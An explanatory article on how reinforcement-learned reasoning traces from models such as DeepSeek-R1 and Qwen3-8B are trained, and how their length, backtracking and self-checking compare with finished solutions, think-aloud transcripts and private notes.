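# How reinforcement-learned reasoning traces differ from human-written reasoning

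## Reasoning traces, how they are trained, and the human texts to set beside them

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write a long working text, called a reasoning trace, before it gives its answer. On a competition mathematics problem, it may write thousands of words of attempts, corrections and checks, then a few lines for the user. Developers also call the trace a chain of thought or the model's thinking. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a convenient example because anyone can read its traces and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes its training at length.

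Many traces sound like a person thinking aloud, with phrases like "wait" and "let me check" where the reasoning changes direction. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps the structure of traces, treats it as an open question whether models are meant to resemble human thinking when they reason in text. Part of the answer lies in how the traces are produced, particularly which stages of training score the words of a trace and which score only the result.

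### Three stages of training

The first stage of training, pretraining, produces a base model. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) at each position in a very large body of text, and training raises the probability of the token that actually appears there. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for DeepSeek-R1, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Pretraining directly shapes the model's wording, because every token in the text is a target. DeepSeek noticed that some of its web pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI models, so the base model had probably picked up some machine-written reasoning before reasoning training began.

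Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, which the model learns to imitate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier report from the same company, describes the common training methods with one formula, in which a coefficient sets how strongly the update affects each token's probability. For supervised fine-tuning the coefficient is 1 for every token of every example. This stage again shapes wording directly, and when the examples are reasoning traces, it determines how the model's traces sound.

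Developers often do this before reinforcement learning, in a step called a warm start (DeepSeek calls it a "cold start"). For DeepSeek-R1, human annotators rewrote model-written traces in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more traces using these as examples, and people checked the output. DeepSeek preferred traces in the first person, mainly because users found them more engaging. DeepSeek-R1's traces therefore sound human partly because of the annotators' work. *DeepSeek-R1* states that the vivid reasoning patterns readers see mostly reflect "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and do not show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence.

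In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a question, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful responses more probable and the others less so, with no target text. In DeepSeek's mathematics data, the reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sister model trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, DeepSeek added only a format reward for placing the reasoning between two tags. It deliberately left out a second model to grade the steps, so nothing scores the wording between the tags. Training still changes the wording because the update acts on tokens, and those tokens come from what the base model was already likely to write.

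Developers can also reward the wording of a trace, as DeepSeek did for the released model, DeepSeek-R1. During reinforcement learning, it added a score for the share of words in the trace that belonged to the target language, which slightly reduced performance. A safety reward also covered the whole response, including the trace, while the helpfulness reward covered only the closing summary. "Outcome-based" therefore describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero much better than it does DeepSeek-R1.

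### One reward step, with numbers

The algorithm in both cases is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. Older methods train a second network to estimate how well a response is going. GRPO drops that network and compares each response with its siblings, the other responses to the same question. If a group of G responses earns the rewards r₁ to r_G, the weight of response i is

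$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model answers one question eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for each correct response and 0.0625 for each wrong one. They sum to 1.5, and the square root of 1.5/8 gives a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct response gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) also divides by the number of responses when it computes the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight would give +1.62 and −0.54, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate. If all eight responses have their tags in order, the format reward raises every score equally and doesn't change these results.

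Every token of the response then gets the same weight. Suppose one of the two correct traces contains the substitution that solved the problem, an irrelevant aside about the problem's wording, and one Chinese word in an English sentence. All three get +1.73. In a wrong trace, a good step gets −0.58, the same as the mistake that led to the wrong answer. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a variant in which a model scores each step separately, which would distinguish the substitution from the aside, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training did not use it.

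The training does not reward stray words in general. If an aside appears at the same rate in right and wrong responses, the upward and downward pushes roughly cancel, since two times 1.73 is about six times 0.58. Over many questions, the update favours whatever accompanies correct answers more often than wrong ones, whether or not it helped. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on 32 questions per step with 16 responses to each, and in groups of that size chance associations can be noticeably reinforced.

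Training reinforces a correct response most strongly when success is rare. If one response in eight is correct, each of its tokens gets a weight of +2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every token gets a weight of zero. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a trade-off of dividing by the standard deviation, which inflates the weights on questions that nearly all responses get right or nearly all get wrong. One lucky response to a hard question, including its quirks of wording, therefore influences the wording of later traces more than a routine success does.

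The *DeepSeekMath* version of the objective also averages each response's contribution over its tokens, so a wrong response of 200 tokens gets a push of about −0.0029 per token, and one of 2,000 tokens only −0.00029. *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) presents this division as a guard against length bias, but *OR Else* credits a revised algorithm, Dr. GRPO, with identifying a bias in the optimization that can favour longer responses. The smaller per-token penalty on long wrong responses is at least one way this could happen. Some of the growth in trace length during training may therefore come from the algorithm, whether or not the extra words are useful.

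Only one part of the GRPO objective, a penalty for departing from a reference copy of the model, holds the model near its earlier way of writing. A coefficient sets the penalty's strength. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek used only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run. DeepSeek chose these settings to balance stability against room for the model to explore.

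### Backtracking and self-verification

The two moves that matter most in the study of traces are backtracking and self-verification. Backtracking is abandoning a line of reasoning and returning to an earlier point, as in "Factoring gets nowhere, so back to the original equation, and this time substitute." Self-verification is checking an intermediate or final result within the trace, as in "That gives x = 3; putting 3 back in, 9 − 6 = 3, which is right." *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) groups them with setting subgoals and working backward from the goal, and places all four in a tradition of research on human problem solving that goes back to Herbert Simon and Allen Newell.

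The border between verification and backtracking is less tidy than the examples suggest. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) has a model label the steps of a trace, with the check that uncovers a failure labelled verification and only the change of course labelled backtracking. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) includes spotting the error in backtracking. It also counts each behaviour at most once per response, so a trace that checks itself forty times scores 1. Counts from different studies are therefore not interchangeable. Some returns to earlier points also fit neither definition well. Marjanović and Patel (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, found that DeepSeek-R1 tends to revisit formulations of a problem that it has already explored, without abandoning much.

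### Finished solutions, think-aloud transcripts and private notes

Whether a trace resembles human reasoning depends on the human text chosen for comparison, because a trace can be close to one kind of text and far from another. A finished solution, such as a textbook proof, a model answer or a good forum post, is written for a reader, with the false starts removed. A think-aloud transcript records what a person says while solving a problem. Private notes are what people write for themselves as they work, on scratch paper, in laboratory notebooks or in early drafts.

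The think-aloud transcript is the closest thing psychology has to a trace. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon set out its theory in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), arguing that people can report what they are attending to at the moment, which is held in a short-term memory with room for perhaps four familiar items. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 mentally might at various points hold the 7, the carried 3, the intermediate product 315 and the final 765, and could say any of these aloud. Someone adding 3 and 4 retrieves the 7 from long-term memory in one step and has no intermediate result to report.

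A transcript therefore leaves a lot out. It records only the results of recognition, recall and well-practised routines, so experts may have less to say about a routine step than novices do. People also tend to fall silent or speak in fragments under high cognitive load, so the transcript can have the least detail at the hardest parts of the problem. Speakers mostly produce incomplete phrases and rarely correct themselves. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) recommends multiplying 24 × 36 as a warm-up and quotes the kind of speech it yields: "carry the 2," "fourteen," "one forty four," "let's see."

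According to the evidence that Ericsson and Simon review, people who only voice their thoughts go through the same sequence of thoughts as people who work in silence. People who must explain themselves to a listener adopt more orderly strategies that are easier to communicate, and their performance usually changes, mostly for the better. Not everyone accepts that voicing thoughts leaves them unchanged, but the best recent test supports this with a small reservation. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, had 640 people think aloud while playing an arithmetic game and compared them with 60 who played without that instruction. Those who talked were slower (125 seconds per problem against 118) and solved slightly fewer problems (49% against 53%), though the gap in problems solved was just short of statistical significance. Both groups found the same problems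 hard. An earlier meta-analysis of 94 studies, which the paper cites, found no sign that thinking aloud changes behaviour. Silence was a bigger problem. Although software reminded quiet participants to speak, 1,240 of 6,400 recordings contained nothing relevant to the task.

There is much less evidence about private notes. Ericsson and Simon's 1980 article draws on older work by Heinz Werner and Bernard Kaplan, who found that descriptions meant for one's own later use are compact and full of idiosyncratic references, and that making them intelligible to someone else takes extra work. Historians of science and psychologists have used laboratory records to reconstruct discoveries, but few people publish their scratch paper.

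Pretraining data contain so much finished reasoning because people mostly write for readers and leave out how they reached their conclusions. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) describe web text as the compressed end product of a longer thought process whose steps the text usually does not show. To test whether the missing steps matter, they had GPT-4o-mini fill in plausible background and reasoning between passages of mathematical web text, then continued training a small model on the result. The model scored 25.4% on a standard set of competition problems, against 5.7% when trained on the raw text and 19.4% when trained on synthetic paraphrases in a step-by-step style. The added steps evidently helped, but they were GPT-4o-mini's tidy guesses, so the experiment cannot show what the human writers had actually thought.

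*DeepSeek-R1* similarly says that human-written answers used for fine-tuning often leave out explicit reflection and checking. It also says elsewhere that the mathematics and code in its pretraining data had exposed the base model to a significant volume of reasoning. These claims can both be true because pretraining data contains an enormous amount of reasoning, most of it cleaned up, with some rougher material from forums, interviews and other people's chatbots.

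### One puzzle in four versions

The puzzle is to make 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8, using each number exactly once with ordinary arithmetic. All four texts are made up for illustration.

| Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|
| Finished solution | Since 8 ÷ 8 = 1 and 7 − 1 = 6, we have 4 × (7 − 8 ÷ 8) = 24. |
| Think-aloud transcript | "Okay, eight fours… thirty-two, minus eight… no, the seven. Um. Four sevens, twenty-eight… [eleven seconds of silence] six. Need a six. Seven minus… oh, eight over eight." |
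| Private notes | 32−8 ✗ (7!) / 28 ✗ / 6·4 ← 7−1 ✓ |
| Model-style trace | We need 24 from 4, 7, 8, 8. Try 8 × 4 = 32. Then 32 − 8 = 24, but the 7 is left over. Wait, every number must be used. Try 4 × 7 = 28. We would need to subtract 4, and 8 and 8 give 0, 1, 16 or 64, so no. Let me go back. 24 = 4 × 6. Can 7, 8, 8 make 6? 8 ÷ 8 = 1 and 7 − 1 = 6. Yes. Let me verify: 4 × (7 − 8 ÷ 8) = 4 × 6 = 24. Each number appears once. Good. |

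The model-style trace contains dead ends, like the transcript and the notes, and complete sentences, like the finished solution. It also spells out sums that the speaker would have recalled, and it has text where the speaker was silent for eleven seconds.

The next two questions need different kinds of evidence. The first is how closely real traces resemble any of these human texts on each feature. A trace may have false starts like those in a transcript but be unlike any human text in its length or mixture of languages. The second is what causes the differences: reinforcement of every token in a response that happened to succeed, the style learned in a warm start, or habits the base model already had. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the natural place to start because it had no example traces to imitate.

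## Training reports: what appeared without human reasoning data

The training report for DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known evidence that long, self-correcting traces can emerge from rewarding right answers. DeepSeek posted the report in January 2025 and later revised it to match the article *Nature* published that September. The article's supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), contains most of the data on the traces' wording.

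### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

DeepSeek put every training question into the same short template, which describes a conversation where a user asks a question and an assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then answers, with separate tags around the reasoning and the answer. DeepSeek left out any instruction to reflect or to use a particular strategy, because it wanted to see what the model would do without one. The template is still not quite neutral, because a base model continues whatever text it receives, and a prompt that introduces someone's thoughts probably makes thought-like text more likely from the start.

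DeepSeek weighted the accuracy and format rewards equally. For code questions, it checked accuracy by running the submitted program against test cases. The reasoning questions covered mathematics (26,000), code (17,000), multiple-choice science (22,000) and logic (15,000), including the make-24 game. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to check. As a result, almost every question had a short answer or a program that a machine could test, and training never rewarded an argument for convincing a reader.

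DeepSeek tracked the model's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high school students in which the average human contestant scored 37.8%. The model began at 15.6%. The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives a final score of 71.0%, and the revised version gives 77.9%. The revised figure is preferable because it also appears in *Nature*. Both versions give 86.7% when the model answers each question many times and the majority answer counts. Some other scores are also the same in both versions, such as 95.9% on a standard set of 500 competition problems.

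### Longer traces and more reflective words

Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands over the run. DeepSeek reports that it capped responses at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and at 65,536 afterwards, and that both length and score jumped when the cap rose. The claim in the revised *DeepSeek-R1* that the growth was "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications" is too strong, because at least the last part of the growth came after DeepSeek raised the cap.

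The supplement also reports how often the model used ten reflective words chosen by three people ("wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check"). The model's use of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

DeepSeek concludes that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages. The spikes may instead result from the cap on response length, which doubled at about the same time. With a higher cap, the model can finish responses that reach a correct answer only after several restarts, and the update then reinforces every word in those responses, including the ones that introduce a restart. DeepSeek's data are consistent with both explanations.

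The fivefold rise in reflective words is also hard to interpret because the responses were getting longer at the same time. If the text grew as fast as the word count for these terms, the model was checking itself no more often per page than before. "But" and "however" also have many uses unrelated to catching a mistake.

### The "aha moment"

The best-known passage in the report comes from an intermediate version of the model. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squares both sides, rearranges, squares again and reaches the quartic x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. After a cut in the printed text, the output continues with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The model then writes that it will reevaluate step by step.

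The algebra printed before that line is correct. The quartic factors into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a), and the only root that satisfies the original equation is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. The model may have gone wrong in the part that DeepSeek cut. After the interruption, it returns to the original equation and squares both sides, as it did the first time. The model mentions an insight, but the excerpt ends before showing one or reaching an answer. The repetition looks a lot like the tendency that Marjanović and Patel found in DeepSeek-R1 to go back over formulations it had already explored.

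DeepSeek changed its account of the "aha moment" between versions of its report. The January 2025 version described a phase in which the model learned to spend more time on a problem by reevaluating its first approach, and cited one passage as evidence. The revised version describes a sudden increase in the use of "wait". A count over a whole training run is stronger evidence than one chosen passage, but the claim is narrower, because a model can write "wait" without reconsidering anything.

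### What DeepSeek disliked, and what it did about it

DeepSeek reported that the traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. In the first version of the paper, it described the model's output as "often not suitable for reading". It suggests that the mixing may come from the base model's data, which are mostly Chinese and English. According to the supplement, DeepSeek-R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas DeepSeek-R1 more often writes "I". Textbook proofs typically use "we", so on this feature the model trained without example traces was closer to a finished solution than to a person thinking aloud.

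The warm-start examples that taught DeepSeek-R1 to sound human came largely from DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek sampled several of that model's responses to each of several thousand questions, kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and used rules to discard repetitive or mixed-language text. It then instructed DeepSeek-V3, its general chat model, to polish the remaining responses and translate the reasoning into the language of the question.

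After the warm start, DeepSeek again saw traces that mixed languages during reinforcement learning, particularly when the training questions came in several languages. It responded with the language-consistency reward, which scores a trace by its share of words in the target language. For an English question, a trace with 900 English words and 100 Chinese words scores 0.9.

GRPO scales rewards within each group, so a difference in language reward that is small next to the whole point for a correct answer can still have a large effect. Suppose all eight responses to a question are correct, seven are entirely in English, and one is a tenth Chinese. Without the language reward, every token gets a weight of zero. With it, the mean language score is 0.9875 and the standard deviation is 0.033, so each token in the mixed response gets a weight of −2.65 and each token in the others gets +0.38. On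 questions that the model already answers reliably, training mainly rewards staying in one language.

The evidence that this reward slightly lowers performance comes from a much smaller distilled model with 7 billion parameters, whose accuracy stayed about the same on AIME and fell slightly on a coding benchmark. Without the reward, that model's traces increasingly mixed languages as training went on, even though it had the same warm-start data as DeepSeek-R1. Other researchers have directly tested the separate question of whether mixing languages helps a model reason.

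In the next stage, DeepSeek sampled about 600,000 reasoning examples from the partly trained model. It described the output as "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read" and removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, then fine-tuned the original base model again on the whole set. In a second round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek sampled responses with less randomness because the earlier setting now led to incoherent text.

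The revised report gives scores after each stage:

| Version | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad (CNMO) 2024 | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 1,444 |
| After the warm start | 59.0% | 58.0% | 1,534 |
| After the first reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 73.9% | 1,687 |
| After the second supervised stage | 78.1% | 77.3% | 1,746 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 2,029 |

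Training on a few thousand rewritten traces, without reinforcement learning, brought the base model most of the way to DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME score. The table only partly supports the first version's claim that examples designed with human priors gave better performance. The claim holds for competitive programming, but DeepSeek-R1 never caught up with DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad, and it also trailed on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). The later stages changed too many things at once to attribute the gap to readability.

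### The same recipe on ten base models

Within days of DeepSeek's release, several groups tried similar training on models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. According to Liu, Chen and colleagues, all of them reported an aha moment, usually along with longer responses. Most of this early work used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested one recipe on ten base models from several families. Each run used GRPO, about 8,000 school and competition mathematics problems, and a reward for correct answers only.

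Because they thought keyword counts track checking and reflection only weakly, they also had GPT-4o read responses to a set of olympiad problems and mark whether each one contained verification, backtracking, subgoal setting or enumeration of cases. The scores below are averages across six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Average score, before and after | What GPT-4o found in the responses |
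|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% → 49.6% | Verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% to about 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% → 22.0% | Verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold from a low start |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% → 29.2% | Verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold from a low start |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1% → 20.9% | Mostly more subgoal setting, with some growth in verification |
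| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% → 55.2% | Frequent from the outset, with little change |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% → 61.9% | Frequent from the outset, with little change |
| Mistral-7B | 5.3% → 18.6% | Rare throughout |

Length grew in nine of the ten models, but self-checking did not always grow with it. In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, responses got longer and scores rose by about 15 points, while the share of responses with each measured behaviour barely changed. That share counts a response only once even if it contains several checks, so there could have been some growth that it doesn't reflect. Zeng and colleagues attribute the early appearance of these behaviours to the large amount of synthetic text in Qwen2.5's pretraining data. Other work has also found reflection in base models before any reinforcement learning.

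Mistral-7B's responses also grew longer, but many hit the length limit, and when the researchers read them they found gibberish in several languages. Judged by average length alone, the model would have seemed to be improving. The tenth model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had the largest gain in score, from 37.2% to 59.5%, without a notable increase in length. Longer traces therefore don't reliably indicate more checking, and a model can improve its score without them.

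The project is also relevant to DeepSeek's warm start. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned models on conventional instruction data before reinforcement learning, as most developers did before DeepSeek-R1. The models improved quickly at first but ended up with lower scores and fewer advanced reasoning behaviours. This fits DeepSeek's complaint that human-written answers lack reflection and checking. DeepSeek's warm-start examples contained both, which may be why they did less harm.

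### A trillion-parameter run

Most replications used small models because large ones are expensive to train this way. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) at Ant Group and Renmin University of China started from a base model with a trillion parameters and used no human-written traces. They reported problems similar to DeepSeek's. Simply scaling up the standard method produced traces that were hard to read and repetitive, and the amount of reasoning did not match what each problem needed.

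They also reported encouraging longer responses. Their base model tended to write short ones, so the first stage used an objective that adds up every token's contribution without dividing by the length of the response. A correct response of 2,000 tokens therefore counts ten times as much as one of 200 tokens with the same reward. They also raised the cap on response length in steps from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. In side experiments on a smaller model, doubling the cap from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens made responses much longer but raised the reward only marginally, and one version of the format reward made length grow uncontrollably with no gain.

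Tang and colleagues then shortened the responses. They sampled several for each question, kept the shortest correct one, had the model cut whatever it judged redundant, and trained the base model afresh on the result. Later stages again divided the reward by response length. AIME 2026 accuracy rose from 84.2% after the first stage to 92.5% after the second round of reinforcement learning, so most of the removed text apparently contributed little to accuracy.

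The paper lists self-verification, "anthropomorphism" and labelled steps ("Step 1:", "Step 2:") among the behaviours that appeared spontaneously, and argues that scale makes hand-designed heuristics redundant. The self-verification may well have come from the reward alone, but the conciseness did not, because the researchers selected for it. To compare readability, they had a language model judge traces on 90 AIME problems, and it strongly preferred theirs to those of four other models. They infer that human readers would also find their traces easier to follow, but a language model's preference can't establish that.

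### What the base model had already read

The main objection to all these reports is that a run without example traces can still start from a model pretrained on many of them. If a base model's web data contain step-by-step answers from other chatbots, reinforcement learning may only bring out a style the model already had.

DeepSeek says the web pages in its training data included OpenAI-written answers by accident. It says it added no synthetic data, but acknowledges that DeepSeek-V3-Base may have learned from those answers indirectly. It also says the mathematics and code in the data enabled the model to produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. DeepSeek removed about six million texts from the mathematics data because they overlapped with test questions. This keeps them from inflating the test scores, but doesn't address any style the model learned from the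 data.

The dates support DeepSeek's case somewhat. Its pretraining data end in July 2024, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and hid the full traces. The machine-written answers in the data were therefore probably tidy explanations from ordinary chatbots, which are a poor source of long passages of false starts. They could still have supplied phrases for admitting and correcting a mistake, as could any help forum. Developers who train on more recent web pages have a bigger problem, because people have since posted many reasoning traces online.

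Mistral-Small-24B is the best counterexample, since the share of its responses with verification or backtracking rose from almost none to about half. But a starting rate near zero only means that the base model rarely checked its work when asked an olympiad question. The habit could still have been in its training data, and reward could then have made it common.

### What a developer's report of one run can establish

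DeepSeek's report of one run shows that a model can learn to produce long, self-correcting traces without training on example traces, at least if its base model's data contained a great deal of worked reasoning. Its accounts of unreadable and mixed-language text are also credible, because a developer has little reason to invent faults in its own model. But the report is a poor guide to how often these behaviors occur. "Occasionally" is not a rate, and DeepSeek chose the "aha" passage because it was interesting.

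Causes are much harder to identify from a single run, because the template, format reward, length cap, algorithm and base model were all used together. Separating their effects takes runs that change one thing at a time, as Zeng and colleagues did with the base model. Nobody can tell from one run how much of the result was luck, either. A second run from the same starting point might have settled on a different stock phrase from "wait", or on none. DeepSeek puts the cost of the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run at about $202,000 in rented computing, which is a lot for a university group but not for a company that wants to answer these questions.

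## Counts of length, backtracking and self-checking in released models

Studying a released model takes far fewer resources than studying a training run, because researchers only have to sample traces from it. They usually cut each trace into segments, label every segment by what it does (calculating, checking, changing course) and count the labels. Counts over hundreds or thousands of traces show how common a behaviour is, unlike a single passage chosen by a developer, but they depend heavily on who labels the segments and by what rule.

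### The anatomy of a DeepSeek-R1 trace

DeepSeek-R1 puts line breaks between its steps, but Marjanović and Patel found that these don't reliably match units of thought. They read traces by hand instead and arrived at four stages:

- **Problem definition.** The model restates the question, typically ending with something like "I need to find".
- **Bloom cycle.** It breaks the problem into parts and reaches an interim answer. This is usually the longest cycle.
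- **Reconstruction cycles.** It reconsiders something from the bloom cycle, often after "Wait" or "Alternatively", and may reach a new interim answer. This stage can repeat many times.
- **Final decision.** It declares itself confident and gives the answer.

GPT-4o then labelled 400 traces using these rules and some human-labelled examples, and the researchers inspected the labels. The traces came equally from four tasks: mathematics, questions with misleading or irrelevant passages attached, grammatically confusing sentences, and harmful requests. The opening and closing stages were about the same length in every task, and most of the difference in length came from the reconstruction cycles.

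One grade-school question asks how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs 2 of blue and half that much white. The model gets 2 + 1 = 3 almost at once, then checks that "that much" refers to the blue fibre, looks for another interpretation, rereads the question, and considers whether "half" could mean half of the total. It arrives at 3 every time. Marjanović and Patel call this repeated return to the same idea "rumination".

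Rechecking can also lead a model from a correct answer to wrong ones. Another problem is to count the ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them must sit together. The model treats the three as one block and gets the correct answer, 720. It then fixes one person's seat and gets 240, returns to 240 in the thirteenth cycle, and gets 480 in the twentieth. The longer cycles generally work through a new approach, while the short ones repeat an old approach or drop a new one unfinished.

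To measure rumination, Marjanović and Patel calculated the share of five-word sequences that repeat within a trace and the variety of its vocabulary. Traces for harder mathematics problems had more repetition and less variety. This is a crude measure, since a long derivation has good reason to repeat expressions. Their more informative finding is that DeepSeek-R1 often writes that it is sure of a point and then checks it again, so its expressions of confidence do not reliably predict whether it is about to stop.

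### Accuracy against length

For each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, Marjanović and Patel sampled 50 traces and sorted them by length into five groups. On several problems, accuracy rose with length to a peak, which they call a "sweet spot", and then fell. The average over all 30 problems followed the same pattern. Multiplication gave a similar result, but only at medium difficulty. The model always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and nearly always failed with more than twelve, whatever the length of the trace. On AIME and two easier mathematics benchmarks, correct traces were shorter on average than wrong ones.

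The AIME comparison is between traces of the same problem, so the problem's difficulty can't explain the peak. It is still unclear whether the extra length causes the errors. Marjanović and Patel suggest that the model may follow a bad approach until it gives up, in which case the length is only a symptom, or that it may find the right answer and then wrongly reject it, in which case the extra checking does harm. The 32,000-token limit may also contribute, since a trace that hit it without an answer would count as both long and wrong.

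They also tested whether the model needs such long traces. On grade-school problems, they cut the trace off at a fixed number of tokens and made the model answer immediately. Uncut traces averaged 1,388 tokens, and cutting nearly half of the output reduced accuracy only slightly. Much of the text is therefore unnecessary for answering easy problems, but this may not hold for AIME problems, where the model may need its false starts.

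### Backtracking in bursts

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, examined where backtracking occurs in a trace. They collected 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, 100 for each of the 60 problems in AIME 2024 and 2025. They treated each non-empty line as a segment, and a typical trace had between 300 and 400 segments. The same model, with its reasoning mode switched off, labelled each segment as continuing, stalling, backtracking or exiting, and gave a confidence for each label.

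Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi measure a backtrack's severity by the confidence score for the label "backtrack", which runs up to 100. A segment counts as a backtrack if this score passes a chosen threshold, even if another label scored higher. Backtracks that start within 500 words of each other belong to the same burst. The table gives their results for AIME 2024 at thresholds from 20 to 40, counting only bursts of two or more backtracks.

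| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 5,752 | 14,898 |
| Traces with at least one backtrack | 93–96% | almost 100% |
| Median position of the first backtrack | about word 2,000 | about word 3,000 |
| Bursts per trace | 1.8–1.9 | 4.7–4.8 |
| Share of backtracks that fall in a burst | 70–73% | 92–93% |
| Chance that a segment in the last twentieth of the trace is a backtrack | 4–5% | 21–25% |

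Nearly every trace backtracks, but correct traces do it earlier, while wrong traces are still backtracking at the end. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi conclude that a trace can still succeed after an early, isolated repair, but that late clusters of repairs are a sign of trouble. Wrong traces also had more bursts of backtracking in all eleven other combinations of model and problem set they tried, and the result held when they changed the 500-word window to 250 or 1,000 words.

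I would trust the direction of this result more than its size. 

In one printed example, the model tries to find a number whose fourth power plus one is divisible by 17² and reaches an equation with no solution. It then writes four successive lines that question whether there is really no solution, note that this contradicts a theorem, suggest an earlier mistake, and locate the mistake in an expansion. The equation does contain an error, with −16 where it should have −17. The method counts these lines as four backtracks and one burst, though a reader might see them as a single reconsideration.

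Problem difficulty probably also explains part of the gap, because the averages pool all problems, and most of the wrong traces and probably most of the long ones come from hard problems. A plain count of backtracks identified wrong traces about as well as the burst measures did, although statistical tests suggest that the bursts carry some extra information.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi discarded every trace above a word limit and reported the accuracy of the rest. On AIME 2025, a limit of 12,000 words raised accuracy from 64.5% to 71.7%, but a limit of 8,000 lowered it to 54.4%, and a limit of 2,000 lowered it to 6.7%. Despite the lower reported figure, the traces within the 8,000-word limit were more accurate than the full set. Of the 3,000 traces, 1,935 were correct, and half of those had no more than 6,385 words. Only about 1,155 traces were within the 8,000-word limit, so at least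 roughly 84% of them must have been correct.

The reported accuracy probably collapses because it is an average over problems, and any problem with no trace short enough to keep scores zero. The 6.7% would then be two problems out of 30. The collapse would show that Qwen3-8B rarely writes short traces for hard problems, but not whether its short traces are worse.

### Counting marker words

Labelling every segment is slow, so many researchers search for words that usually accompany a change of course, such as "wait" and "alternatively". The resulting counts are close to counts of "wait" alone. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) classes an output as self-reflective if it contains at least one word from a fixed list, and "wait" made up about 97.2% of the instances found. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) uses a much longer list, but "wait"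 still made up 87% of the matches in its category for reversals.

This invented trace, about a train that covers 60 km with a stop on the way, shows what can go wrong:

> At 90 km/h, 60 km takes 40 minutes. The wait at the station adds 5, so 45 minutes. However, the question is in hours, so 0.75. Wait, 40 + 5 = 45, yes. The average speed is 60 ÷ 0.75 = 90. No, 80.

A search for "wait" and "however" returns three matches, none of which is a backtrack. One refers to a stop at a station, one introduces a change of units, and one introduces a check that confirms the result. The only correction, from 90 to 80, contains neither word.

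Researchers also disagree about what the words mean. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) classifies "wait" as reflection and "alternatively" as backtracking, while the chemistry study classifies them as reversal and branching. *CODA* (2026) includes "yet" among its 17 reflective words. Using a language model to classify the behaviors doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to write its instructions. The instructions for mathematics problems in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) list "But" and "However" as signs of backtracking and exclude minor arithmetic corrections. Those in *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) include explicit admissions of a mistake and exclude a "however" that doesn't admit one. The train example's "No, 80" would probably count under the second set of instructions but not the first.

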